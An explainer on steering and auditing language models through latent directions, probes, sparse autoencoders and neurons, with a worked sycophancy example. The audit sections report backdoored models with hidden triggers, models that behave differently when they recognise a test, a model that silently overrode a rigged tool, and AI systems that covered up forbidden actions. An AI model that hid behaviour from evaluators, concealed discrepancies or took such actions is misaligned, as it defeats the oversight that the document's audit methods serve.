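# Auditing and adjusting deployed generative models by steering disentangled latent attributes

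## What disentangled attributes are and how steering one works

A generative model is a program that has learned from examples to produce text, images or other data. It computes long lists of numbers between input and output, and patterns in those numbers correspond to some properties of the output that people can name, called *attributes*, such as politeness, refusal or the apparent age of a face. Attributes are *disentangled* when each can change without the others changing, and *entangled* when they change together. *Steering* means shifting an attribute by altering the numbers while the model runs, without changing the model's weights, which are the values it learned in training. Developers and outside researchers use the same patterns to *audit* a model, which means investigating what it does and why.

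Suppose a company runs a customer-service assistant on an open language model and finds that it flatters customers. It calls their questions brilliant and tells some who say something false that they are right. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy and have studied it closely. The company wants to know what inside the model causes the behaviour and to reduce it without retraining.

### Activations, layers and directions

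A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, it holds a list of numbers, usually a few thousand long, called the activation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, describes how each layer computes something from this list and adds the result back in. At any layer, the list therefore equals the encoding of the input plus everything that earlier layers have added. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Steering adds one more vector to the total, which is the same kind of operation that the layers perform, and every later layer works from the altered sum.

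A list of *d* numbers is also a point in a space with *d* dimensions, and most steering assumes that an attribute corresponds to one fixed direction in that space. Under this assumption, called the linear representation hypothesis, the further an activation extends along the direction, the more of the attribute is present, and pushing the activation along it should put more of the attribute into the output. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as an approximation that holds in some settings. Researchers have read and steered many attributes with single directions, but they have also found that networks encode some information along curves or across several interacting subspaces. According to the survey, a direction that changes a behaviour may also be only one of several encodings of it, which matters to the company.

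The simplest way to get a direction for flattery is to collect responses that flatter and responses that do not, average the activations in each group, and subtract one average from the other.

### The basic edit

With that vector in hand, the edit is one line of arithmetic:

h′ = h + αv

Here *h* is the activation at the chosen layer, *v* is the steering vector and α is the steering strength. A positive α adds the attribute and a negative α takes it away.

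Imagine a model whose activations have only two numbers, and let the current activation be h = (2, 1). Let flattery lie along v = (0.6, 0.8), a vector of length one. To read how much flattery is present, multiply matching entries and add them up: 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Now set α = −2. The new activation is (2 − 1.2, 1 − 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6), and its flattery reading is zero. Two other attributes, with directions invented for the example, come out differently:

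| Attribute | Direction | Reading before | Reading after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | (0.6, 0.8) | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Formality | (0.8, −0.6) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Warmth | (1, 0) | 2.0 | 0.8 |

Formality is perpendicular to flattery, so the edit does not change its reading. Warmth points partly in the same direction as flattery, so the edit lowers its reading by 1.2. In general, the edit changes the reading along any other direction of length one by α times the cosine of the angle between the two directions. The cosine is 1 when the directions are the same and 0 when they are perpendicular. This calculation holds only at the layer where the edit is made. Later layers apply nonlinear functions to the result, so formality could still change in the finished text.

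The example also shows why side effects are hard to avoid. A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, so the third attribute had to overlap with at least one of the others. Real models have thousands of dimensions, but they seem to encode even more attributes, which researchers call superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated it in small networks but left unclear how much carries over to real ones. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, explain why superposition can work. Most attributes are absent from any given input, so those with overlapping directions are seldom present together, and a nonlinear function can suppress the small interference that remains. But when two attributes share a single dimension, even the best linear readout leaves at least half the variance of each unexplained, however rare they are. Superposition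 is still a hypothesis in large language models, since single neurons can respond to several unrelated things for other reasons, as Barez and colleagues note.

The size of α can only be interpreted relative to the size of the model's activations. Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, steered two open models away from sycophancy with vectors of length one. They chose strengths of around 2,000 for Google's Gemma 2 27B and around 200 for Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B, because Qwen's activations are smaller at the layer where they intervened. At a strength of 500, one of their vectors reduced Qwen to repeating "the truth that is the truth".

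### Reading an attribute and changing it

Multiplying the activation by *v* measures an attribute, and adding a multiple of *v* changes it. The same vector can sometimes do both. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes a sycophancy vector in two open models. The vector was active before a sycophantic response began, so it could serve as a warning, and adding it to the activations produced sycophancy.

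Being able to read an attribute from a model's activations does not guarantee being able to steer it, though. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) studied two ways a model gives in when a user pushes back. In factual sycophancy, it accepts a false claim that it had just corrected, and in opinion sycophancy, it endorses an opinion on which it had been neutral. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, probes (simple classifiers that read an attribute from activations) recognised the two about equally well, scoring 0.91 and 0.92 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Steering moved the rate of opinion sycophancy by 59 percentage points but the rate of factual sycophancy by only 22. The comparison is imperfect because the steering vectors and probes were calculated differently, and the researchers suspect that quirks in their factual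 data explain part of the gap. Shi and colleagues apply the same caution in their scale of evidence. They place a successful probe near the bottom because a model can hold information that it never uses, while claims near the top require intervening and measuring the effect on behaviour.

A successful edit doesn't necessarily reveal what caused the behaviour. Kelkar and colleagues took an existing vector for the role of a sceptic, which had been extracted without any sycophancy data. On Gemma it cut sycophantic answers by 9.6 percentage points from a starting rate of 59.7%, slightly more than the 8.9 points from a vector built from sycophancy examples. The two vectors were nearly perpendicular. So the company could reduce flattery with a vector that has little to do with whatever was producing it.

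To reach a diagnosis, the company would first have to ask whether it has one problem or two. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) compared three behaviours: agreeing with a false claim, agreeing with a true one, and praising the user. They used arithmetic and simple facts, and kept only questions the model answered correctly when nobody pressed it. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for true and false agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.99. By layer 25 the similarity had fallen to 0.07. The direction for praise stayed nearly perpendicular to both throughout.

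They then steered along each direction. Pushing towards false agreement changed its rate by 16.6 percentage points on average across layers, while the more affected of the other two behaviours changed by 1.0. Separation was less clean in Llama-3.1-8B, where steering praise changed its rate by 38.8 points and that of another behaviour by 7.9. These results are strong evidence that the behaviours are separate. However, the unsteered models hardly ever praised users or agreed with false claims on these questions, so the researchers showed that they could increase both behaviours independently, whereas the company wants to reduce them. Still, a company that suppresses praise should not assume that false agreement will fall with it.

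### Where disentanglement came from

The term comes from an earlier line of work, mostly on images, whose aim was to train models to keep attributes apart from the start. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, define a disentangled representation as one in which single latent units respond to single factors behind the data, such as an object's size or position, and stay relatively unaffected by the rest. (A latent unit is one number in the model's internal encoding.)

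Their method modifies the variational autoencoder, or VAE, which consists of two networks. An encoder turns an image *x* into a probability distribution over a short list of latent numbers *z*, and a decoder rebuilds the image from *z*. Training maximises

E[log p(x|z)] − β · D(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first term is high when the decoder reconstructs the image well from values of *z* drawn from the encoder's distribution q(z|x). The second term penalizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which measures how far the encoder's distribution departs from a fixed "prior" distribution p(z). Here the prior is a standard Gaussian, whose coordinates are independent of one another. An ordinary VAE has β = 1. Raising β increases the penalty for passing information through *z* and pushes its coordinates towards independence. The hope is that, if independent factors generated the images, the code that reconstructs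 them with the smallest penalty will give each factor its own coordinate.

Raising β produced disentangled attributes on simple data. Higgins and colleagues drew 737,280 small images of hearts, ovals and squares that varied in position, size and rotation. To score a model, they took pairs of images that agreed in one factor and differed at random in the others, then used a linear classifier to identify the shared factor from the differences in *z*. The classifier was correct 99.2% of the time with β = 4 and 61.6% of the time with an ordinary VAE. On photographs of faces, an ordinary VAE mixed the angle of the head with emotion and gender, and a high β separated them.

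Raising β makes reconstructions blurrier, and the model may drop factors that change only a few pixels. Beyond a certain β, the code has too little room for all the factors and becomes entangled again. Someone also has to choose β, either with some labelled data or by looking at how each coordinate changes the pictures. Independence alone is not enough because, as the β-VAE paper acknowledges, standard statistical methods produce independent coordinates that match no factor a person would recognise.

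### Why unlabelled data cannot pick out the axes

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, turned that worry into a theorem. Gaussian coordinates make it easy to see. Take images that vary in size *s* and brightness *b*, and let the two follow independent standard Gaussian distributions. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees:

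u = (s + b)/√2 and w = (b − s)/√2

The probability of any pair (s, b) depends only on s² + b², its squared distance from the centre. A rotation preserves that distance, so u² + w² = s² + b², and the pair (u, w) has the same distribution as (s, b). The new coordinates are therefore also independent standard Gaussians, but each mixes the two attributes. Making an object one unit larger raises *u* by about 0.71 and lowers *w* by the same amount.

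A decoder that receives *u* and *w* can rotate them back into size and brightness, and so produce the same images with the same frequencies as a decoder that receives size and brightness directly. Unlabeled images alone therefore provide no evidence for one set of axes over the other.

The theorem extends this well beyond Gaussians. Whenever two or more latent coordinates are independent, there are infinitely many ways to transform them that leave their distribution unchanged and make every new coordinate depend on every old one. A learning method that uses only the data cannot distinguish the separate version from the mixed ones. Locatello and colleagues leave open the possibility of success in practice, but conclude that it has to come from assumptions built into the model that happen to suit the data. One such assumption in the β-VAE is that, for a given image, the encoder gives each coordinate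 its own variance and no correlation with the others. This restriction can favour some axes over their rotations.

To test whether the assumptions in use were good enough, the same team trained more than 12,000 models. They ran six variants of the VAE on seven data sets at six penalty strengths, with 50 random starting points for each combination. The choice of method explained on average 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%. The rest was due to the random start, and a model with a bad setting could outscore one with a good setting if it had a luckier start.

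Reconstruction error and the other scores that need no labels did not reliably identify the lucky runs. When both the data set and the measure changed, the settings that had previously done best did at least as well as a randomly chosen model only 54.9% of the time. The team also found no reliable sign that disentangled models needed fewer examples to learn later tasks, though they cautioned that few of their models were well disentangled. An extended version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), added that a model can count as disentangled by one measure but not by another.

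### Extracting directions from models already trained

To steer a language model, researchers look for directions in the finished model, because models such as Gemma and Llama were not trained with a penalty that separates flattery from agreement. They find these directions either from labelled examples, as in the flattery case, or with sparse autoencoders, small networks that break activations into many candidate directions. Similar searches work on image generators.

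Using labels partly avoids the theorem, which concerns learning without them. A person who sorts responses into flattering and not flattering supplies the information that unlabelled data lack. But the labels identify only the attribute that the person labelled. They do not make its direction perpendicular to those of other attributes, and the model's training did not aim for that either, so the separation has to be measured. Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas (2026), in *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features*, give the crowding of attributes in ordinary activations as a reason why edits there can blend one attribute into another.

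The answer also differs between models. Baez and colleagues found that the steering vectors for factual and opinion sycophancy had a cosine similarity of 0.84 in Gemma-3-12B and −0.11 in Llama-3.1-8B. A probe trained only on factual cases scored 0.91 on opinion cases in Gemma and 0.61, not far above chance, in Llama. One vector works for both kinds in Gemma, but the team got better results in Llama by applying two vectors, each with its own strength. Before responses became unusable, a single combined vector could reduce opinion sycophancy to 14%, and the pair could reduce it to 7%.

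## Finding attributes inside a trained model and checking what they stand for

To steer its assistant, the company with the flattery problem first has to find a direction for flattery. It can look for one because it runs an open model. Someone who can use a model only through a provider's interface sees the text but not the activations, so they can't use any of the methods in this section. The methods differ mainly in how much a person has to label first, and some need no labels.

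### Difference of means

This is the subtraction already described for flattery, written as a formula:

v = (1/n) Σ h⁺ − (1/m) Σ h⁻

The h⁺ are activations from *n* texts that have the attribute, and the h⁻ are activations from *m* texts that lack it. All come from the same layer, often at the last token.

The vector includes every average difference between the two groups, wanted or not. Suppose the company also wants a direction for formality, and the formal emails it collects happen to be longer than the informal ones. Let the first number in the activation track formality and the second length. If the formal emails average (2, 1) and the informal ones (0, 0), then v = (2, 1). Adding half of v to an activation raises formality by 1 and length by 0.5, so the assistant would become wordier as well as more formal.

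Matched pairs remove this problem. If someone rewrites each informal email in a formal style at the same length, both groups have the same average length and v = (2, 0). Averaging the differences within pairs gives the same vector as subtracting the two averages, so the benefit comes entirely from the matching. But matching removes only the differences the person thought to control. For example, if the formal versions also apologise more, the vector will represent apology as well as formality.

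Using more prompt pairs dilutes accidental differences between the prompts, though a single pair can work well. *Towards LLM Guardrails via Sparse Representation Steering* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on Google's Gemma-2-2B-it. A vector from one pair raised the refusal rate on harmful requests from 94.0% to 98.5%, and a vector from many pairs raised it to 99.0%. With 200 test prompts, the gap between the two vectors is one prompt. The model already refused almost all of these requests without steering, so the test left little room for the vectors to differ.

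### Probes

A probe uses the same labelled texts but fits a classifier to them, most often this one:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and training adjusts *w* and *b* until the probabilities match the labels. Since *w* is a vector in activation space, it can also be tried as a steering direction.

The best direction for reading an attribute can differ from the direction along which the attribute moves the activation. Suppose an activation is h = (a + n, n), where *a* is the attribute and *n* is an unrelated disturbance. Subtracting the second number from the first gives *a* exactly, so the perfect probe is w = (1, −1). But raising *a* by one moves the activation by (1, 0). Steering along *w* would also lower the second number, which doesn't depend on the attribute. Difference of means gives the right steering direction here, as long as *n*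 has the same average in both groups.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, compared difference of means with the probe on six behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B, including refusal and sycophancy. They scored each vector by how much it raised the share of responses that went in the intended direction. Difference of means did at least as well as the probe on five of the six behaviours, and its largest lead, 38% to 24%, was on coordinating with other AI systems. They used only 50 prompts per behaviour, so one prompt changes the share by two percentage points, and most of the other gaps are only one or two prompts.

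A probe direction can also fail outright. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues worked with 16 models with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger in the input switches on. They built a probe direction from six questions Anthropic had published for catching such models. Steering along it worked no better than steering along random directions. A direction built from the trigger did better, but a user would not normally know the trigger.

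### Directions learned by optimisation

Labels can also take the form of desired outputs. The researcher freezes the model's weights, adds a vector *v* at one layer, and adjusts *v* by gradient descent to make the desired answer *y* to each prompt *x* as probable as possible:

minimise over v: −Σ log p(y | x, v)

A vector that has the right effect on a model may not stand for any concept. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, learned a single vector that steered a model towards a different task at each of four strengths. Hewitt also learned two vectors that each steered well for one task, but whose sum steered for an unrelated one. If each direction simply stood for one concept, increasing the strength would produce more of that concept, and adding two vectors would produce both concepts.

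Hewitt deliberately constructed these cases, so they do not show that a vector averaged from examples usually behaves this way. But because such cases are possible, a company that optimises a vector to reduce flattery has to test it at the exact strength it will use, and again whenever it combines it with another vector.

### Sparse autoencoders

Labelled examples can only find attributes that somebody thought to label. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) trains on unlabelled activations and can turn up others. Its encoder converts an activation *h* into a much longer list *z*, with one entry per feature:

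z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of directions, one for each feature:

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Training adjusts both networks to minimise the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total activity of the features:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ z

The penalty determines which way of rebuilding an activation training favours. The earlier two-number example had three directions: flattery (0.6, 0.8), formality (0.8, −0.6) and warmth (1, 0). The activation (2, 0) is exactly equal to both 2 × warmth and 1.2 × flattery + 1.6 × formality. The penalty is 2λ for the first and 2.8λ for the second, so training favours the first. Unlabelled data alone cannot determine which axes are right, so the choice here depends on the assumption that few features are active at once. If the model computes flattery and formality but never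 warmth, training will still favour warmth.

The penalty pushes every active feature to be a little weaker than it should be. The top-k variant avoids this by keeping only the *k* largest entries of *z*, setting the rest to zero and training on reconstruction error alone. Another common variant, JumpReLU, zeroes every entry below a threshold.

To steer with a feature, one can clamp its activity to a chosen value or add its decoder direction to the activation. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) explains why the decoder is a better source of directions than the encoder. It treats an SAE as a set of probes with unknown labels, so the encoder's weights, like those of other probes, may partly serve to cancel noise, whereas the decoder's directions describe what each feature contributes to the activation.

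Training produces numbered features without names. To label them automatically, researchers collect the passages on which a feature is most active and ask a language model what the passages have in common. A second model can then test the description by using it to predict the feature's activity. The same method works on other units, such as individual neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used neuron descriptions of this kind, and each description was the best of 20 candidates on this test.

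If the company can score its assistant's replies, it can also choose features by their correlation with the score. *CorrSteer* (2025) correlates the score with each feature's peak activity while the model writes its answer, then adds the chosen features' decoder directions, scaled by their average activity in successful answers. The method needs no contrasting pairs, but its performance kept improving until it had about 4,000 scored samples.

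Training an SAE on a large model takes a lot of compute. Anthropic (2024) needed eight months to go from training SAEs on a one-layer model to training them on Claude 3 Sonnet, which was already in production. For popular open models, others have already trained SAEs. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, has more than 64 million features for ten Gemma 3 models.

Features can also come from transcoders, which are closely related to SAEs. A transcoder learns to predict the output of a layer's multilayer perceptron (MLP) from its input, whereas an SAE reconstructs activations without using the input that produced them. Ordinary models have no known vectors to check these features against, but *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compared the two methods on a model built so that each MLP output is a sum of a few known vectors. The transcoder's directions had an average cosine similarity to the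 true vectors 52.6% higher than the SAE's.

### Using a dictionary to clean a labelled vector

A company that has both labelled examples and a ready-made SAE can combine them. Zhao and colleagues encode every example with the SAE, keep the *k* features whose average activity differs most between the two labelled groups, and set the rest to zero. They decode the result, add back the SAE's original reconstruction error, and compute the difference of means from these cleaned activations. This is meant to remove features that differ slightly by chance.

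The gains are small. With the best *k* for each behaviour, Zhao and colleagues improved on plain difference of means for five of the six. Choosing *k* after seeing the results overstates the gain, so a fixed *k* gives a fairer comparison. Keeping 1,000 features raises the average success rate over the six behaviours from 19.7% to 23.3%, but keeping 5,000 lowers it to 19.0%. For vectors from probes, cleaning lowered the average at every *k* they tried.

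He et al. use a stricter filter. They keep features that are active on examples of the desired attribute but never on the opposite examples, and features with the reverse pattern. While the model runs, they strengthen the first group, set the second to zero and decode. This raised refusals to 100%, one percentage point above the ordinary vector built from many pairs. Grammatical errors rose from 0.78 to 0.95 per hundred tokens, compared with 1.18 for the ordinary vector. However, the SAE has to run alongside the model, whereas *CorrSteer* needs it only beforehand.

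### The model's own neurons

SAEs became popular because interpreting individual neurons seemed hopeless. Each MLP computes several thousand intermediate numbers, called neurons, and each neuron multiplies a fixed vector by its activity and adds the result to the residual stream. A neuron therefore already works somewhat like a steering vector that the model applies in certain contexts. But Anthropic's *decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, and most researchers concluded that neurons were the wrong unit to interpret.

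Several groups reopened the question in 2026. Arora and colleagues tested whether Llama 3.1 8B picks the right verb form after phrases such as "The athlete that the managers". When they fixed all but about 200 neurons at their average activity, the model preferred the right form almost as strongly as before. Neurons looked much worse in earlier comparisons partly because those comparisons used the MLP's output, where the same task takes about 100 times as many units.

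The team then asked the model for the capital of the state containing a given city. On most of the 50 questions, changing the activity of a single neuron, whose label mentions state capitals, made the model's top answer the state instead of its capital. But Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete account of a behaviour still involves too many neurons for a person to read easily. For Dallas, they picked out 23 neurons with meaningful labels from 257.

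Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%. That model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through a small part of the network. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same rise in loss in 23 open models, with less favourable results. The smallest Gemma 3 model had to keep 37.9% of its neurons on each token and the largest 21.5%, but the largest still needed about twenty times as many neurons, so an auditor has more to examine per token in larger models.

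How well single neurons represent attributes also depends on the layer and the attribute. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* reports that early layers spread many attributes over combinations of neurons, while middle layers have neurons that seem dedicated to a single attribute. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) looked for detectors of 1,500 two-word phrases in Gemma 3 4B. A transcoder had a feature that fired most strongly on the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, while neurons almost never did.

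Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that neurons steer about as well as trained methods and detect harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neuron labels are also becoming easier to find. In November 2026, Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* announced 8.6 million neurons from nine models, with 1.3 million explanations from its community. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, disputes that superposition explains tangled neurons and proposes, as a working hypothesis, that the real causes in an early image model were flaws in the architecture and weak tools.

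### Choosing a method

| Method | Data | Computing | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | Texts with and without the attribute, preferably in matched pairs | One pass of each text through the model | A first attempt at steering a known attribute |
| Probe | The same, plus texts held back for testing | The same, plus fitting a small classifier | Detecting a known attribute |
| Optimised vector | Prompts with desired answers | Many passes, forwards and backwards | Cases where only the effect matters |
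| SAE or transcoder | Unlabelled text for training; labels or scores to pick features | Heavy, unless a ready-made dictionary exists | Searching for attributes nobody listed in advance |
| SAE-cleaned vector | Labelled texts and an existing SAE | Slightly more than difference of means | A plain vector that works but damages the text |
| Neurons | None to obtain the units; text to describe them | No training | Models without a dictionary |

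The company already knows what it is looking for, so it should start with matched pairs and difference of means. If customers were complaining and nobody could say what was wrong, it would do better to start with a dictionary or a set of labelled neurons.

### Checking a direction

Each method produces a vector that someone has to name, and the name is a guess until it is tested. Testing on examples left out of the calculation shows whether a probe has memorised its data. But if those examples come from the same collection of emails, a vector that tracks length could still pass as one that tracks formality, because the formal emails will be longer there too. The company should test on a different kind of text, such as chat messages, or include long informal emails and short formal ones.

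A classifier can score highly by reading neurons that don't represent the attribute it is meant to detect. In the search for two-word phrases, a classifier that read neurons scored 0.988 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing, yet the neurons it picked hardly ever fired most strongly on the phrase in question. They tracked something else that occurred alongside it. Shabalin and Piotrowski found this by reading the text on which each neuron was most active. This check takes minutes and is worth doing for any unit that someone intends to rely on.

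Steering needs controls as well. Pushing an activation hard in any direction changes the output, so a steering vector should outperform random vectors of the same length at the same layer. The probe direction in *Ghost Hunt* failed this test. A second control is to shuffle the labels and repeat the whole procedure. If the shuffled version works too, the effect comes from the texts or the method rather than the attribute. For difference of means, shuffling makes most of the differences cancel and leaves a short vector, so a fair comparison requires scaling it up to the original length.

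*CorrSteer* ran both controls on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Its chosen features raised Gemma-2 2B's score from 52.2% to 55.5%, while features picked at random or with shuffled labels lowered it to about 6%. *CorrSteer* treats this as confirmation that the chosen features capture something real. But guessing among four options would score 25%, so the control features must have stopped the model from giving usable answers. The result shows that the choice of features matters, but it is weaker evidence about why the chosen ones help. A control that left the model able to answer would be more informative.

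A label also has to be tested against the unit's effect on the output, because most labels describe only what makes the unit fire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the word "John" to the output, whether the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, or the author of the fourth Gospel. Its effect is simple, but the inputs that activate it look like a jumble of unrelated topics, and its automatic description doesn't mention John. Anthropic has also found that an SAE feature's label doesn't always predict the effect of steering it.

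Tigges and colleagues tested their descriptions of neurons in several ways, some much harder than others. A judge model that read only the description could distinguish passages on which the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is easy, though, since a vague description of the general topic might be enough to pass it. In a harder test, they switched a neuron off and replaced its activity with values predicted from the description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage. They also used the descriptions to write new passages, which made neurons fire more strongly than any text in a collection of ten billion tokens. The company could easily do something similar by writing new flattering replies and polite replies without flattery, then checking whether its flattery unit responds differently to the two.

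### When the dictionary changes, so do the features

Feature splitting is one reason the label on an SAE feature can mislead. A small dictionary may have a single feature for formality, while a larger one may replace it with separate features for legal, academic and ceremonial writing. If one of these is labeled "formal", turning it down would leave the others untouched, and measuring it would miss most formal text.

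Feature absorption is harder to notice. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for formality and another for legal notices, which are nearly always formal. If the two directions are perpendicular and each feature has an activity of 1, reconstructing a legal notice from both incurs a penalty of 2λ. A single feature that points halfway between them gives the same reconstruction with an activity of 1.41 and a penalty of 1.41λ. Training therefore tends to build formality into the legal feature and leave the formality feature inactive on legal notices. The top-k variant has a similar tendency because merging the features frees one of the *k* places.

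Because of absorption, an inactive feature is poor evidence that the attribute is absent. Anyone who uses a feature to detect an attribute should test it on human-labelled texts and examine the ones it misses. If the misses are all of one kind, absorption is a likely cause. Splitting and absorption are not inevitable. Shabalin and Piotrowski did not see either in their transcoders by default, though some changes to the training caused them.

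A more basic problem is that training the same dictionary twice gives different features. Paulo and Belrose showed that SAEs with different random starting values learn mostly different features. Shabalin and Piotrowski repeated the test with pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, and counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with those of a feature in the other run.

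| Features in the dictionary | Shared with the other run | Part of the dictionary | Part of all feature activations | Shared features that match a single neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 30% | 29.6% | 78% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 13% | 21.6% | 67% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 2% | 13.7% | 48% |

Making the dictionary about thirty times larger only doubled the number of stable features, and many of those were copies of the model's own neurons. Some of the instability comes from random initialization. In a top-k transcoder with 262,000 features, the features that matched no neuron still had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 with their starting directions, while those that matched a neuron had moved almost completely away from theirs. The unmatched features also did little to explain how the layer's output responds to small changes in its input.

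These results depend partly on how the dictionary is trained. In JumpReLU transcoders, many features recurred across runs without matching a neuron, and most active features moved well away from where they started. The matching rule is also strict, so two runs that cover the same attribute but divide it into different features can count as disagreeing. Still, anyone who sees a feature labeled "flattery" should assume the label applies only to that dictionary. If the company moves to a larger or retrained dictionary, it has to find the feature again and repeat the tests.

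Defenders of SAEs can reply that a dictionary need not be unique to be useful. If an SAE is a set of probes without labels, as *Steering LLMs?* proposes, there is no reason to expect only one good set, just as many different classifiers can detect flattery. A feature that detects flattery in new text and reduces flattery when turned down does what the company needs, whether or not a second training run would find it. Shabalin and Piotrowski's own transcoders include a feature for the colour red, which combines a few neurons that each also respond to other things.

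This reply is convincing for steering and detection, because the company can test the particular feature it uses. It is less convincing for diagnosis. The claim that a model has its own internal concept of flattery, and acts on it, needs more evidence than one useful feature, and a feature that vanishes when the dictionary is retrained is weak support for it. Even Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model represents colours and phrases the way their transcoders do.

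## Auditing a model for unwanted or hidden behaviour

The company can now detect flattery and reduce it. It still doesn't know why its assistant flatters, or whether the assistant also does something worse that no customer has noticed. An audit tries to answer both questions, usually in these steps:

1. Start from a suspicion, such as "the assistant praises customers who complain", or collect odd outputs and search them without one.
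2. Look for features, neurons or directions that are unusually active on those outputs.
3. If someone has fine-tuned the model (trained it further on a smaller data set), compare its activations before and after.
4. Steer each candidate up and down to see whether the behaviour comes and goes with it.
5. Confirm the explanation with a method that doesn't rely on the one that suggested it.

An auditor can also talk to the model, which is enough for many behaviours. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains why Anthropic also wants to examine a model's internals. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so a model's text may reveal less and less about what led to an action. Anthropic also has to explain real incidents in which AI systems attacked outside computers or tried to cover up forbidden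 actions.

### Searching without a suspicion

An auditor without a suspicion can search an SAE's features, but has to interpret long lists of them. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained a tool that describes an activation in ordinary sentences. It has two parts: a verbaliser V, which turns an activation *h* into a short text, and a reconstructor R, which turns the text back into an activation. Training minimises the average reconstruction error:

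E‖h − R(V(h))‖²

The text must therefore contain enough information to rebuild *h*. The formula does not reward text for being true or even readable. Both parts start as copies of the audited model and are first trained on summaries of ordinary passages, which seems to keep the descriptions readable. After training, the tools recover 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

Anthropic used the tool in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one such case, the descriptions mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They suspected faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in its original language,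 and they later found such examples in the training data. A specific question would probably not have led them there, because nobody had a reason to ask whether the model took the user for a Russian speaker.

In another case, the auditors rigged a calculator tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model answered 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions referred to deception at the token where the model gave its answer, but not before, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive. They checked this with attribution graphs, which estimate how much each SAE feature contributed to an output. The graphs showed that the model had worked out 491 while reading the question and relied more on that result than on the tool's.

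Such checks are necessary because the descriptions often contain invented details. A description of a passage on Korean history may name the right dynasty but add a king the passage never mentions. General themes are more reliable than specifics, and a claim that recurs over several neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could measure this only for claims about the text, because they had no ground truth for claims about what the model believed.

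This matters most for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with customers. The team sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description referred to a test. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never wrote that it suspected anything. They also flagged two of 50 real coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a rate below 1% for ordinary conversations on Claude.ai.

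Steering the model towards or away from evaluation awareness changed the number of flags in the expected direction, and more realistic prompts reduced the number or left it unchanged. So the measure can be used to compare two tests, but it can't give the probability that a model suspects either one. It can also miss obvious cases. On a test of whether the model would blackmail someone, it flagged fewer transcripts than the number in which the model openly voiced suspicion, apparently because the 50 tokens rarely fell in the relevant passage.

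### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

If the company fine-tuned its assistant on past support conversations, it can ask what that training changed. Anthropic compares this approach, called model diffing, to reviewing the 50 lines that changed in a program instead of rereading a million. With an SAE, the company would run both versions on the same prompts and subtract the average activity of each feature *i*:

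Δᵢ = mean zᵢ (after) − mean zᵢ (before)

The features with the largest increases are the candidates. The subtraction is valid only if each feature still means the same thing after fine-tuning, which the company would have to check.

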